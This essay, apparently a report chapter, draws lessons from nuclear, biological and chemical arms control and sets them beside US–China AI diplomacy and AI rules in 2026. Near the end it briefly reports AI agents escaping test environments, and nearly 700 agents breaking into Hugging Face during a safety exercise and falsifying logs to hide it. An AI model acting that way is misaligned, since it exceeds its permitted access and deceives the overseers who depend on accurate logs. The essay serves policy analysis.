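New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its main limits for another year if the United States did the same, but President Trump turned him down. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. By October, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, the two countries had no treaty, no tacit understanding and no talks on a new treaty, for the first time since the 1970s. A few Cold War agreements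 on avoiding accidental war remained, but none limited weapons.

Trump wants any new treaty to include China, and the United States is unwilling to limit its own arsenal while China's is growing. On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable, and Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) points out that the three countries, along with Britain and France, have held such a dialogue since 2010 without tangible results.

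China rejects three-way cuts because its arsenal is much smaller. It had about 600 warheads in early 2025, while the United States and Russia had more than 5,000 each. A freeze would keep China behind, and equal limits would require the other two to make most of the cuts. Inspections would also put China at greater risk than its rivals, because a smaller force depends more on hiding.

A third country also makes it harder to define a fair limit. If three rivals have equal arsenals, any two of them together have twice as many weapons as the third. Russia also says it can't ignore the British and French arsenals, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí hạt nhân*. The Soviet Union made a similar argument in 1972, when it claimed a right to more submarines if America's allies built more, but the United States rejected that claim.

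### Parity or fear of war

Kokeyev and Androsov argue that parity, or rough equality of strength, made serious talks possible. A country that is behind has good reason to refuse a freeze, and one that is far ahead has little reason to offer equal limits. The rival explanation is that the two governments agreed because they feared nuclear war.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war, at a time when the United States had seven or eight times as many warheads. Fear helped produce the partial test ban and a direct communications link between the two capitals within a year. But it did not produce limits on missiles, and the Soviet Union spent the rest of the decade catching up. The two countries agreed to limits in 1972, when tensions were lower and the Soviet Union had nearly closed the gap. Fear rose again in the early 1980s,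 and in 1983 the Soviet Union walked out of the missile talks.

On this record, parity explains limits on whole arsenals better than fear of war does. Parity did not have to be exact, as the 1972 figures show, because each side could already destroy the other and gained little from having somewhat more weapons. It is not a condition of every arms agreement, since Japan accepted a smaller fleet than its rivals in 1922. It was also not enough by itself. The American and Soviet arsenals were about as equal in 1980 as in 1987, when Gorbachev accepted inspectors and gave up more than twice as many missiles as Reagan. They were still roughly equal when New START expired. Fear of war better explains Gorbachev's choice, because he cared less about the balance of weapons than about the chance that somebody would use them.

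## The bans on biological and chemical weapons

On 10 April 1972, the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans members from making or keeping germs and toxins as weapons. It already had a weapons programme that the treaty forbade, and it expanded that programme into the largest of its kind in the world. People who doubt that autocracies keep agreements cite this case more often than any other. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention covers a similar kind of weapon and has a much better record.

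### Giving up a weapon first

President Richard Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that the United States would give up biological weapons, whatever other countries did. The country destroyed its stocks over the next few years, with American and foreign journalists watching, and kept only defensive research. Nixon kept chemical weapons but promised not to use them first.

Nixon warned that biological weapons could cause global epidemics. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* dismisses this reason because none of the germs in the American arsenal spread from person to person. A more plausible motive was American planners' fear that poorer, hostile countries would copy the weapons as a "poor man's atomic bomb". A country with nuclear weapons gains little from a second means of mass killing and loses some of its advantage if a cheap one spreads. Nixon also faced protests over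 the use of herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam.

On this reasoning, the United States was better off stopping even if the Soviet Union continued, which is the reverse of a prisoner's dilemma. But Soviet generals valued the weapons more than American generals did, so the American example gave them no reason to stop.

### A treaty without inspectors

Governments had long discussed chemical and biological weapons together. In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons first, and in 1971 the Soviet Union dropped its objections. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975. It bans germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, so whether a laboratory is legal depends on what its owners intend.

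The Soviet Union refused inspectors, as it did in the missile talks. The United States did not insist on them, because it had already given up its biological weapons and relied on its nuclear arsenal to deter a biological attack. A treaty member that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any investigation.

Without inspections, the United States also had no accepted way to prove that it had stopped. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former army laboratories that the Americans were converting to cancer research. He complained that the visit was superficial.

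### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since about 1928, but by the late 1960s some officers thought the programme was achieving little. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the decision to expand it to between 1969 and 1971. The influential biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov wanted money for genetic engineering, a field in which Soviet science was far behind. He argued that the Pentagon would probably use genetic engineering to make new weapons. He reportedly said that the party would not pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support".

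A secret 1971 decree created Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian drug and vaccine organisation but answered to the Defence Ministry. In 1974 another decree promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry. The programme eventually included five military sites and nearly 50 institutes and factories under civilian cover, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. Because the work was illegal, Moscow kept it more secret than its nuclear weapons.

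KGB officers told the scientists that the United States was still making biological weapons, so the Soviet Union had to as well. Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officials knew this was false but that military planners may have believed it. In the Soviet Union, an article about a new weapon usually meant that the government approved of it, so officers could easily misread speculation in American military journals. A history by Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg finds that Soviet officials appear to have increased anthrax production partly because they wrongly believed the Americans were still making biological weapons, according to *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012). American intelligence may have encouraged this belief. Raymond Garthoff, a former US diplomat, has written that the FBI fed Moscow false reports of a hidden American programme.

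Distrust therefore probably made the programme bigger, but it only weakly explains why the programme existed. Ovchinnikov wanted funds and the general in charge of biological warfare wanted to save his department, so both had reason to warn of an American threat whether or not they believed in it.

### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April and May 1979, at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a city east of the Urals. The Soviet government blamed infected meat. US agencies suspected a leak from a military laboratory in the city. Such a leak would suggest that the Soviet Union was breaking the Biological Weapons Convention.

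Soviet doctors presented the meat explanation in the United States in 1988. Some American scientists who heard them, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found it plausible but wanted more evidence. They got permission to investigate in Sverdlovsk in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes what they found.

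The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team worked from gravestones, interviews with families, pathologists' notes and a list of the dead that the government had used to pay compensation. They mapped where 66 of the patients had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Sixty were in a narrow strip about 4 km long, running from the military laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Sheep and cattle had died of anthrax in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 km away.

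Five of the patients lived and worked elsewhere but had attended a reservist training course at an army base inside the strip. The course began on Monday 2 April. Weather records from the airport showed that the wind blew along the line for most of that day, and on no other day between the start of the course and the first illnesses. Cases caused by infected meat would not have lined up with the wind, and the autopsies also showed that the victims had breathed the bacteria in.

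This is very strong evidence for where and when the leak happened, but not for how. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system, and that hundreds of thousands might have died if the wind had been blowing towards the rest of the city. He did not work at the laboratory, so his account is second-hand. Sahl, Pearson and colleagues later examined DNA from the victims' tissue and found a strain much like natural ones, with no sign of genetic engineering (*A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*, 2016).

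### Defectors and the admission of 1992

Western governments learned the scale of the programme from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989, and Alibekov left for the United States in 1992. The programme had continued under Mikhail Gorbachev while American inspectors were watching the gates of the missile factory at Votkinsk. A government can therefore accept strict inspection under one treaty while cheating on another that has no inspections.

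Boris Yeltsin, who became Russia's president in 1991, was the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region at the time of the leak. In May 1992 a newspaper quoted him as saying that the KGB had admitted that "our military developments were the cause". He acknowledged that the Soviet Union had broken the convention and ordered the work to stop. That September, Russia agreed with the United States and Britain to allow visits to its biological sites. When the Russians suggested that Washington make a similar gesture, an American official told the Los Angeles Times (1992) that the two countries were in very different positions, because only one had violated the treaty for 20 years.

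Visitors saw some of the civilian sites, but the Defence Ministry never opened its own laboratories. Since Vladimir Putin came to power, Russia has said that all the Soviet work was defensive. Zilinskas fears that the closed laboratories could support a new weapons programme, but offers no direct evidence that one exists.

### What the deception cost

The other members faced a danger they did not know about and had not prepared for. Scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas in interviews that Soviet planners considered using biological weapons against the survivors of a nuclear war and against China. The deception also harmed later arms control, because anyone who proposes a ban without inspections now has to address the Soviet example.

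The secret Soviet biological weapons program did not change the balance of power. The United States could still retaliate with nuclear weapons, and neither it nor Britain resumed making biological weapons after learning of the program. Moscow could not use its arsenal to deter or threaten anyone without admitting that it existed. Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons therefore looks sound even in hindsight, though only because no war tested it.

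The case is weaker evidence about technologies that could give a state that cheats a decisive lead. The United States could safely be wrong about Soviet compliance for 18 years because it had another way to deter an attack. A state that stopped developing AI while its rival continued in secret might have no such protection.

### Why inspecting biology is hard

A factory that grows bacteria for a vaccine uses much the same equipment as one that grows them for a weapon. A defence laboratory has to keep dangerous germs to test vaccines and masks against them. An inspector also learns little from the size of a stock, because a small sample can be grown into a large one. The Soviet programme took advantage of these difficulties, and an inspector in a Biopreparat institute could have seen real work on medicines.

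In 1986 the members agreed to exchange information about their laboratories each year, but few did so regularly. By 1993 only 58 of more than 130 members had ever taken part, and 12 had done so in all seven rounds, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm.

In 1992 and 1993, a group of government experts called VEREX examined 21 ways to check compliance, from satellite photographs and reviews of scientific papers to interviews and sampling inside laboratories. They concluded that no single measure could reliably distinguish forbidden from permitted work. A paper from the 1994 BWC Special Conference noted that a combination of measures could provide useful information.

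Combining measures also produces more false alarms. Suppose that each of three independent checks catches a cheating laboratory 30 per cent of the time and wrongly flags an honest one 5 per cent of the time. Together they catch 66 per cent of cheats (1 − 0.7³) but flag 14 per cent of honest laboratories (1 − 0.95³). If one of 1,000 laboratories were cheating, inspectors would have to clear about 140 honest ones. They would need another way to settle doubtful cases, such as a longer visit.

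### The failed protocol

From 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, regular visits to declared sites, and investigations of suspected breaches. In July 2001, over 50 of the roughly 55 countries in the talks supported using the chairman's draft as the basis for a final text, according to *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* by Pearson, Dando and Sims. The United States then rejected the draft and the whole approach behind it, and the talks collapsed.

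The American negotiator, Mahley (2001), explained in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* why the United States rejected the protocol. The United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, and the list changed constantly. Inspectors could visit only a few, mostly in countries unlikely to cheat. Those visits might expose American defences against biological attack or drug companies' trade secrets. Washington had also concluded that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not give reliable answers. Mahley also objected that some countries wanted existing export controls to end once the protocol was in force. Their demand might have blocked an agreement even without the American rejection.

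Random visits are more likely to reach a large weapons programme than a small one, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a country has 10,000 relevant sites and inspectors visit 50 of them at random each year. If it hides a weapons programme at one site, they have a 0.5 per cent chance of visiting that site each year, or about 5 per cent over ten years. If the programme is spread across 50 sites, as the Soviet one was, they have about a 22 per cent chance of visiting at least one each year, and 92 per cent over ten years. They might still fail to recognise what they saw, but the protocol would have made a programme on the Soviet scale much riskier, though it would have done little against a small one.

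Supporters of the protocol had this kind of deterrence in mind. They expected it to make a government planning to cheat less sure of getting away with it, but did not expect it to prove compliance. The United States judged the draft mainly by whether it could verify compliance, a standard the draft was bound to fail.

The United States also had secret biological work of its own. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed that a Pentagon agency had built a small germ plant from ordinary commercial equipment to see how easily someone else could do it. The project supported the American claim that such plants are hard to find, but it was also the kind of work that the United States would have had to explain to inspectors.

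### The chemical weapons ban

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, and 193 countries have joined. It requires each member to declare its chemical weapons, destroy them under inspection, and open much of its chemical industry to routine visits. The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, with the strictest rules for the first. The first schedule covers nerve agents and other chemicals with almost no peaceful use. The third covers chemicals that industry makes in large amounts, such as phosgene, which was used as a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics.

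| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1975 | 1997 |
| Declarations | Annual exchange, which many members skip | Weapons, weapons plants and many civilian plants |
| Routine inspections | None | Yes |
| If a member suspects cheating | Complaint to the Security Council, where any of five countries has a veto | Inspection on request, unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote to stop it |
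| Permanent staff | A handful | About 500 |

The suspected country cannot refuse an inspection on request, called a challenge inspection, though it may cover sensitive equipment and negotiate over which rooms the inspectors enter. No member has ever asked for one. A government that asked would risk exposing its intelligence sources, and would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing. The United States also weakened the system when it joined. Its law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country.

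Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, most of them Russian or American. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in 2017. The United States destroyed the last of the declared weapons in July 2023, 11 years after the final deadline, but governments can leave weapons out of their declarations.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to bomb the country. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. International investigators later found that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in several attacks after Syria joined, including a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017 that killed more than 80 people. In 2021 the other members suspended Syria's voting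 rights, while Russia protected it in the UN Security Council. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities promised to help find any remaining chemical weapons.

Russia may also have kept some chemical weapons. In March 2018, less than six months after inspectors confirmed that it had destroyed its declared stock, someone poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury with a type of nerve agent that Soviet chemists had developed. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied it.

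### Why the chemical ban has done better

Inspections explain less of the difference than the destroyed tonnage suggests. The US Congress ordered the destruction of most of the country's old chemical weapons in 1985, eight years before governments signed the treaty, and Washington and Moscow agreed to deep cuts in 1990. Neither thought the weapons were worth much compared with its nuclear arsenal. Inspectors reassured each side that the other was destroying its stock, which probably made it easier to finish. They mostly checked what Syria had declared, so they did not stop it from cheating. But the treaty also gave them the staff, laboratories and authority to investigate the attacks, which made the cheating harder to deny.

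Industry support mainly helps explain how the Chemical Weapons Convention came into being. American chemical companies helped design its inspections and lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty, partly because it restricts trade with countries that don't join. Drug companies were more wary of the proposed protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, because visiting inspectors might learn valuable secrets from how their equipment was arranged. But companies owned none of the military stocks, so their support cannot explain why states destroyed them.

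The difference in technology is more basic, because it made both inspections and industry's support easier to get for the chemical ban. An army needs chemical weapons by the tonne. Mahley pointed out that relatively few plants make the main ingredients, and that these plants need recognisable equipment to handle toxic and corrosive materials. An undeclared plant of that kind is suspicious in itself, as an undeclared uranium mine would have been under the American plan of 1946, but there are few such signs of biological weapons work.

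However, technology was not enough without a treaty that provided for inspectors. Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran in the 1980s, although it had joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of such weapons but had no inspectors. With only two conventions to compare, nobody can say exactly how much each difference between them contributed.

People still disagree about whether the chemical model could work for biology. Dando and Whitby (2025) think the biological ban will probably need similar declarations, visits and inspections to be effective, though they do not expect quick progress. Mahley thought the model did not apply. The calculation above suggests that each is partly right, since visits could expose a large programme but would probably miss a small one.

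The Toda Peace Institute concludes from the failed protocol that governments should start early on designing ways to check compliance with limits on AI, because the work is so hard. The chemical treaty supports this advice. Governments held trial inspections at chemical plants for several years before they signed it, so they knew what inspectors would need to see and what companies would want to hide.

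## How Washington and Beijing have responded to calls for AI restraint

By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to hold regular talks on AI risks and to warn each other about serious AI incidents. American officials said the two presidents also wanted humans in charge of major military decisions. Neither government had agreed to slow AI development. Both restrict AI companies at home, but they worry about different dangers, so which looks stricter depends on the danger being considered.

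### First exchanges

Officials from the two countries held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI systems, must control any decision to use nuclear weapons (China Focus, *The Window Before the Workarounds*, 2026). The agreement required little of either side, because neither is known to have planned to let a computer launch missiles, and it did not cover AI that sorts radar warnings or recommends targets to the people who decide.

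The two governments' approaches diverged in 2025. On his first day back in office, Donald Trump revoked a Biden order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. In July he published an AI action plan titled "Winning the Race". Three days later China's premier, Li Qiang, presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai. It calls for common technical standards, risk assessment and help for poorer countries, with the United Nations as the main forum. Li also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, which China offered to host. The plan sets no limit on AI development, and much of it is about spreading AI faster.

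AI was on the agenda again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent named weaponisation and runaway AI as risks for the leaders to discuss, according to Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*. The columnist had recently told a counterpart in Beijing that Washington and Moscow took more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build up their nuclear coordination. "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," the counterpart replied. This was only one conversation, but it suggests that the Cold War treaties Americans like to cite may not appeal to Chinese officials, because they remember that the Soviet Union collapsed.

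### The calls for a slowdown

When Amodei and other AI executives called for slower development in September 2026, both governments rejected the calls, in different words. On 14 September Reuters asked China's Foreign Ministry about the calls and about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would threaten American security. The spokesman answered that threat narratives and vicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst interviewed by The Indian Express, points out that the spokesman was replying to Amodei's framing and took no position on any particular way of slowing down.

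On the same day, a Chinese standards committee published a document listing several of the dangers that Amodei had described. Some Chinese officials evidently agree with him about some of the dangers, even though the Foreign Ministry rejected the claims he made alongside them.

Trump asked American companies not to slow down. Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman argued for international cooperation during the UN General Assembly that month, and Trump rejected it in his own address (Bharath Reddy of India's Takshashila Institution, *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable*, The Indian Express). Before Xi's visit to Washington, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Mint. Xi's public remarks that week put more weight on keeping AI under human control.

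### The Washington summit

Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, met on 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters to prepare for the summit, according to The Straits Times' *US Treasury’s Bessent and China’s He Lifeng meet ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn reports that China's Commerce Ministry later called their conversation the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade talks. The same officials therefore negotiate over both AI and tariffs, and a trade dispute could easily interrupt both sets of talks. The trade truce had been extended by only two months, to about 10 January 2027.

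By the end of Xi's visit on 25 September, the two governments had set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and agreed to establish a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House named the dialogue the US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue and said that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term. China's Foreign Ministry kept writing "AI" and, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, said only that it respected the American wording.

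The announcements left out most of the details a channel would need to work. The Greek technology site InfoCom noted that the White House gave no starting date and did not explain which incidents would count or what each side would have to share. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an incident meant a stolen model, an intrusion by AI or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the channel.

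On 28 September, Guo Jiakun of China's Foreign Ministry said Beijing was willing to keep talking to Washington but wanted the UN to remain the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

### The unwritten understanding in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific summit. Before the meeting, Bessent said that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences on AI (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*), but he expected them to compare how they test advanced models before release.

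The United States and China clashed over AI in the days before Trump and Xi met. The United States and nine other countries signed a declaration on AI, and on 16 November a Chinese spokeswoman objected to drawing lines by ideology and forming closed circles, according to Yicai. The same day, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that stops Chinese companies from renting certain advanced chips in other countries, which took effect on the day of the meeting. Officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The Treasury, which Bessent heads, was therefore running the safety talks with China while helping to draft new limits on its AI industry.

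In the Chinese account of the meeting, Xi called for both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always stays under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

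VOA reports that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that China's summary mentions human control of AI in general but no limits on military systems. The public evidence for the agreement is one American official's description of it, which the Chinese text neither confirms nor contradicts.

Bessent's version covers far more than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons and is much vaguer. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm every strike. For a drone swarm with 500 targets, an officer spending ten seconds on each would need 83 minutes to confirm every strike, but only a moment to approve the operation. Armed forces that want AI for its speed will prefer the looser reading. Seven weeks before Shenzhen, the US secretary of war, Pete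 Hegseth, had announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's army also wants AI to speed up its decisions, and that commanders under pressure may come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless somebody defines which decisions must stay with people. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes.

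Trump's tone changed after Shenzhen. On 20 November he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" because super intelligence (SI) "may be too super", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), but he gave no details. At the same press conference, he said that "whoever wins SI wins".

### Whether the November talks took place

The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed the next round of the dialogue for 27 November. On 24 November, a column in Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, still described the round as due that month. By 5 December neither government appeared to have published a result, and it was unclear from public reports whether the round had taken place. The incident channel also had no announced starting date.

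On 1 December, China's Commerce Ministry complained that American limits on chips and remote computing were meant to suppress Chinese AI (Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*). Trump and Xi expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The political scientist Kuo Yu-jen thinks this slow progress suits Beijing. In *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), Kuo says the year's summits achieved Xi's aim to "keep dragging things out and keep talking". That may be true of trade, where China gains from a truce that postpones new tariffs, but it is less clear for AI, because the United States tightened its chip controls while the talks continued.

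### Rules at home

China's main binding rules are the Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, which took effect in 2023. They apply to companies that offer AI to the public in mainland China, but not to models that a company develops and never offers to the public. Some of the companies covered must pass a security assessment and file details with the regulator before launch, and must then police what their systems produce and protect their users. Zhao explains that regulators can inspect the training data and the algorithms.

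The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published on 14 September by China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, covers more of the risks Amodei fears. It lists recursive self-improvement, models that deceive their evaluators and models that break out of test environments, and it recommends that developers check safety during training. But the framework is only guidance, and no current Chinese rule gives outside evaluators the continuing access to a lab that Amodei wants. TC260 has also written a practice guide on deploying AI agents and a draft guide on developing them, neither of which is mandatory.

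In the United States, federal limits on AI are mostly voluntary. On 29 September 2026 companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Six of them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

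The binding U.S. rules come from the states, but in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. California's law has been in force since January 2026. New York's takes effect in January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's law is the first state law to require yearly independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

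Congress has passed nothing comparable. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Neither country has such legally enforced pacing now. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of it would not take effect for 18 months.

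| Measure | Legal force | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| China: Interim Measures (2023) | Binding | Checks on data and content for public services, some before launch |
| China: Framework 3.0 (2026) | Guidance | Attention to loss of control, including during training |
| US: White House Accord (2026) | Voluntary | Safety teams and outside auditors |
| California: SB 53 (2026) | Binding | Published safety plans, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports within 15 days |
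| New York: RAISE Act (from 2027) | Binding | Published safety plans, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois: SB 315 (from 2027) | Binding | Yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| Bills in Congress | Not law | A federal regulator that could block dangerous models |

### Content and dangerous capabilities

China's binding AI rules, which people usually have in mind when they call its regulation strict, are mainly about content. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks that a company has to test for before launch, such as answers that threaten state power, discriminate against a group or infringe somebody's privacy. The company has to write at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions on a separate list of those it should not answer.

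These thresholds may be adequate for preventing political embarrassment, where an occasional bad answer does limited harm, but they would be far too loose for instructions on making a biological weapon. If a model answers 5 per cent of forbidden questions, and each attempt is independent, somebody who tries 50 versions of a question has a 92 per cent chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95^50). A company can work hard on what its model says about Chinese politics without making the model much harder to misuse. The weak resistance of DeepSeek's model to malicious requests, in the US government test mentioned earlier, is consistent with this.

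The US Constitution's protection of free speech leaves the government little power over what a chatbot says. California's law instead concerns catastrophes, defined as incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It also requires large developers to report on risks from models they use only internally. China's binding rules do not cover such models, although agents from several American companies escaped from their test environments in 2026 before the companies had released the models.

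China built its system for regulating AI to control content, but the system could also help control capabilities. Chinese regulators already have a register of AI services and can keep a service off the market, so they could require tests for dangerous abilities without creating new institutions. Washington would first have to create a regulator. The Chinese system is weakest for models with open weights. Zhao observes that publishing the weights may not count as providing a service, and the developer cannot recall copies once people have downloaded them.

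### Whether democracies are the cautious side

Amodei's proposal assumes that democracies would set careful rules and that autocracies would need persuading. The governments' public positions do not fit this assumption well. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, China signed a declaration on safe and inclusive AI, while the United States and Britain refused. In 2026 the American president rejected a slowdown that the heads of the leading American AI companies had requested.

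About 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a set of principles on military AI in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. At the next such meeting, in February 2026, neither the United States nor China signed.

Signing a declaration commits a government to little, so domestic law is better evidence of restraint, and it does not show that democracies or autocracies are more restrained overall. American caution comes mostly from state legislatures, members of Congress, company employees and voters rather than from the president. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called for a ban on superintelligence, which a member of China's legislature would be unlikely to do in public without the party's approval. An open political system lets people demand restraint, but it also lets a president ignore them for years. China's party leaders could impose restraint quickly if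 they wanted to, but so far they have imposed it mainly on speech.

### Beijing's motives

Some evidence suggests that Beijing's concern is real. On 1 September, about ten days before the American executives made their appeal, China's internet regulator warned that frontier models might bypass the sandboxes meant to contain them. The warning was therefore not a response to the executives. Chinese companies also have to spend time and money meeting the requirements before launch. Reddy also reports that officials have discussed with industry whether to restrict foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. Such a restriction would hurt companies that have won users abroad by giving their models away, though it might also keep valuable technology at home.

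Other evidence is consistent with China being behind and wanting time to catch up. The phrase "human control" commits China to nothing specific. A UN process would take years, and it would give many votes to countries that want access to AI and few to the countries that build it. Chinese officials criticise chip controls in the same statements that praise cooperation, and they have not offered to limit the training of any Chinese model.

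China would gain from a slowdown that bound only American companies, but a freeze on both sides would leave it in second place. Beijing attacked Amodei after he called for a slowdown, probably because his plan also included tighter controls on chips. If it had wanted only to hold the Americans back, it might have welcomed his call and asked Washington to act on it.

Most likely, technical officials in Beijing are worried, but their worry has not yet changed what the leadership will give up. China's diplomatic language about fairness and the UN serves its interests whether or not its leaders fear losing control. A binding rule that slowed China's own best labs would be convincing evidence of that fear, especially if it targeted models that are never released to the public.

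### Washington's motives

Trump has consistently opposed slowing AI development, which suggests that he means it. According to VOA, he told the Asia-Pacific summit that AI is "almost completely good", with some bad elements that need watching. He has also argued throughout that restrictions would hand the lead to China. His administration can fairly point out that nobody has yet shown that either country could verify a slowdown in the other's laboratories.

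Washington also resists restraint for economic reasons. Trump told Fox News that he was open to reasonable rules but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". AI companies make up much of the American stock market, and the data centres they build add to the economic growth he promises voters.

The wish to stay ahead of China explains less of Trump's AI policy than it seems to. It does not explain why he approved H200 chip sales to China, a decision that The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) attributes to fear of disrupted trade. A leader who cared mainly about staying ahead would also see some appeal in a mutual freeze, because it would keep the United States first for as long as it lasted. Trump's refusal of a freeze makes more sense if he doubts the danger of AI or is unwilling to make the sacrifices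 needed to reduce it.

Events may be changing that. He announced the "joint guardrails" after a series of technology outages led him to replace the White House cyber director, and after midterm elections in which voters from both parties opposed the unchecked growth of data centres. One press conference is weak evidence of a new policy, but if the policy does change, voters and the outages will probably have influenced it more than the arguments of AI executives.

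### Warnings about incidents

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the modest results of September may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes any agreement on AI harder. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future. Both still see some use in talking, and most specialists expect any early progress to come from warnings about incidents.

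An incident in 2026 made the case for such warnings much stronger. According to VOA, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Another government could easily mistake such an accident for an attack.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to require its large AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then need a shared threshold for passing those reports to each other. Chan suggests limiting the channel to incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, would send any incident involving nuclear command systems directly to the two countries' leaders.

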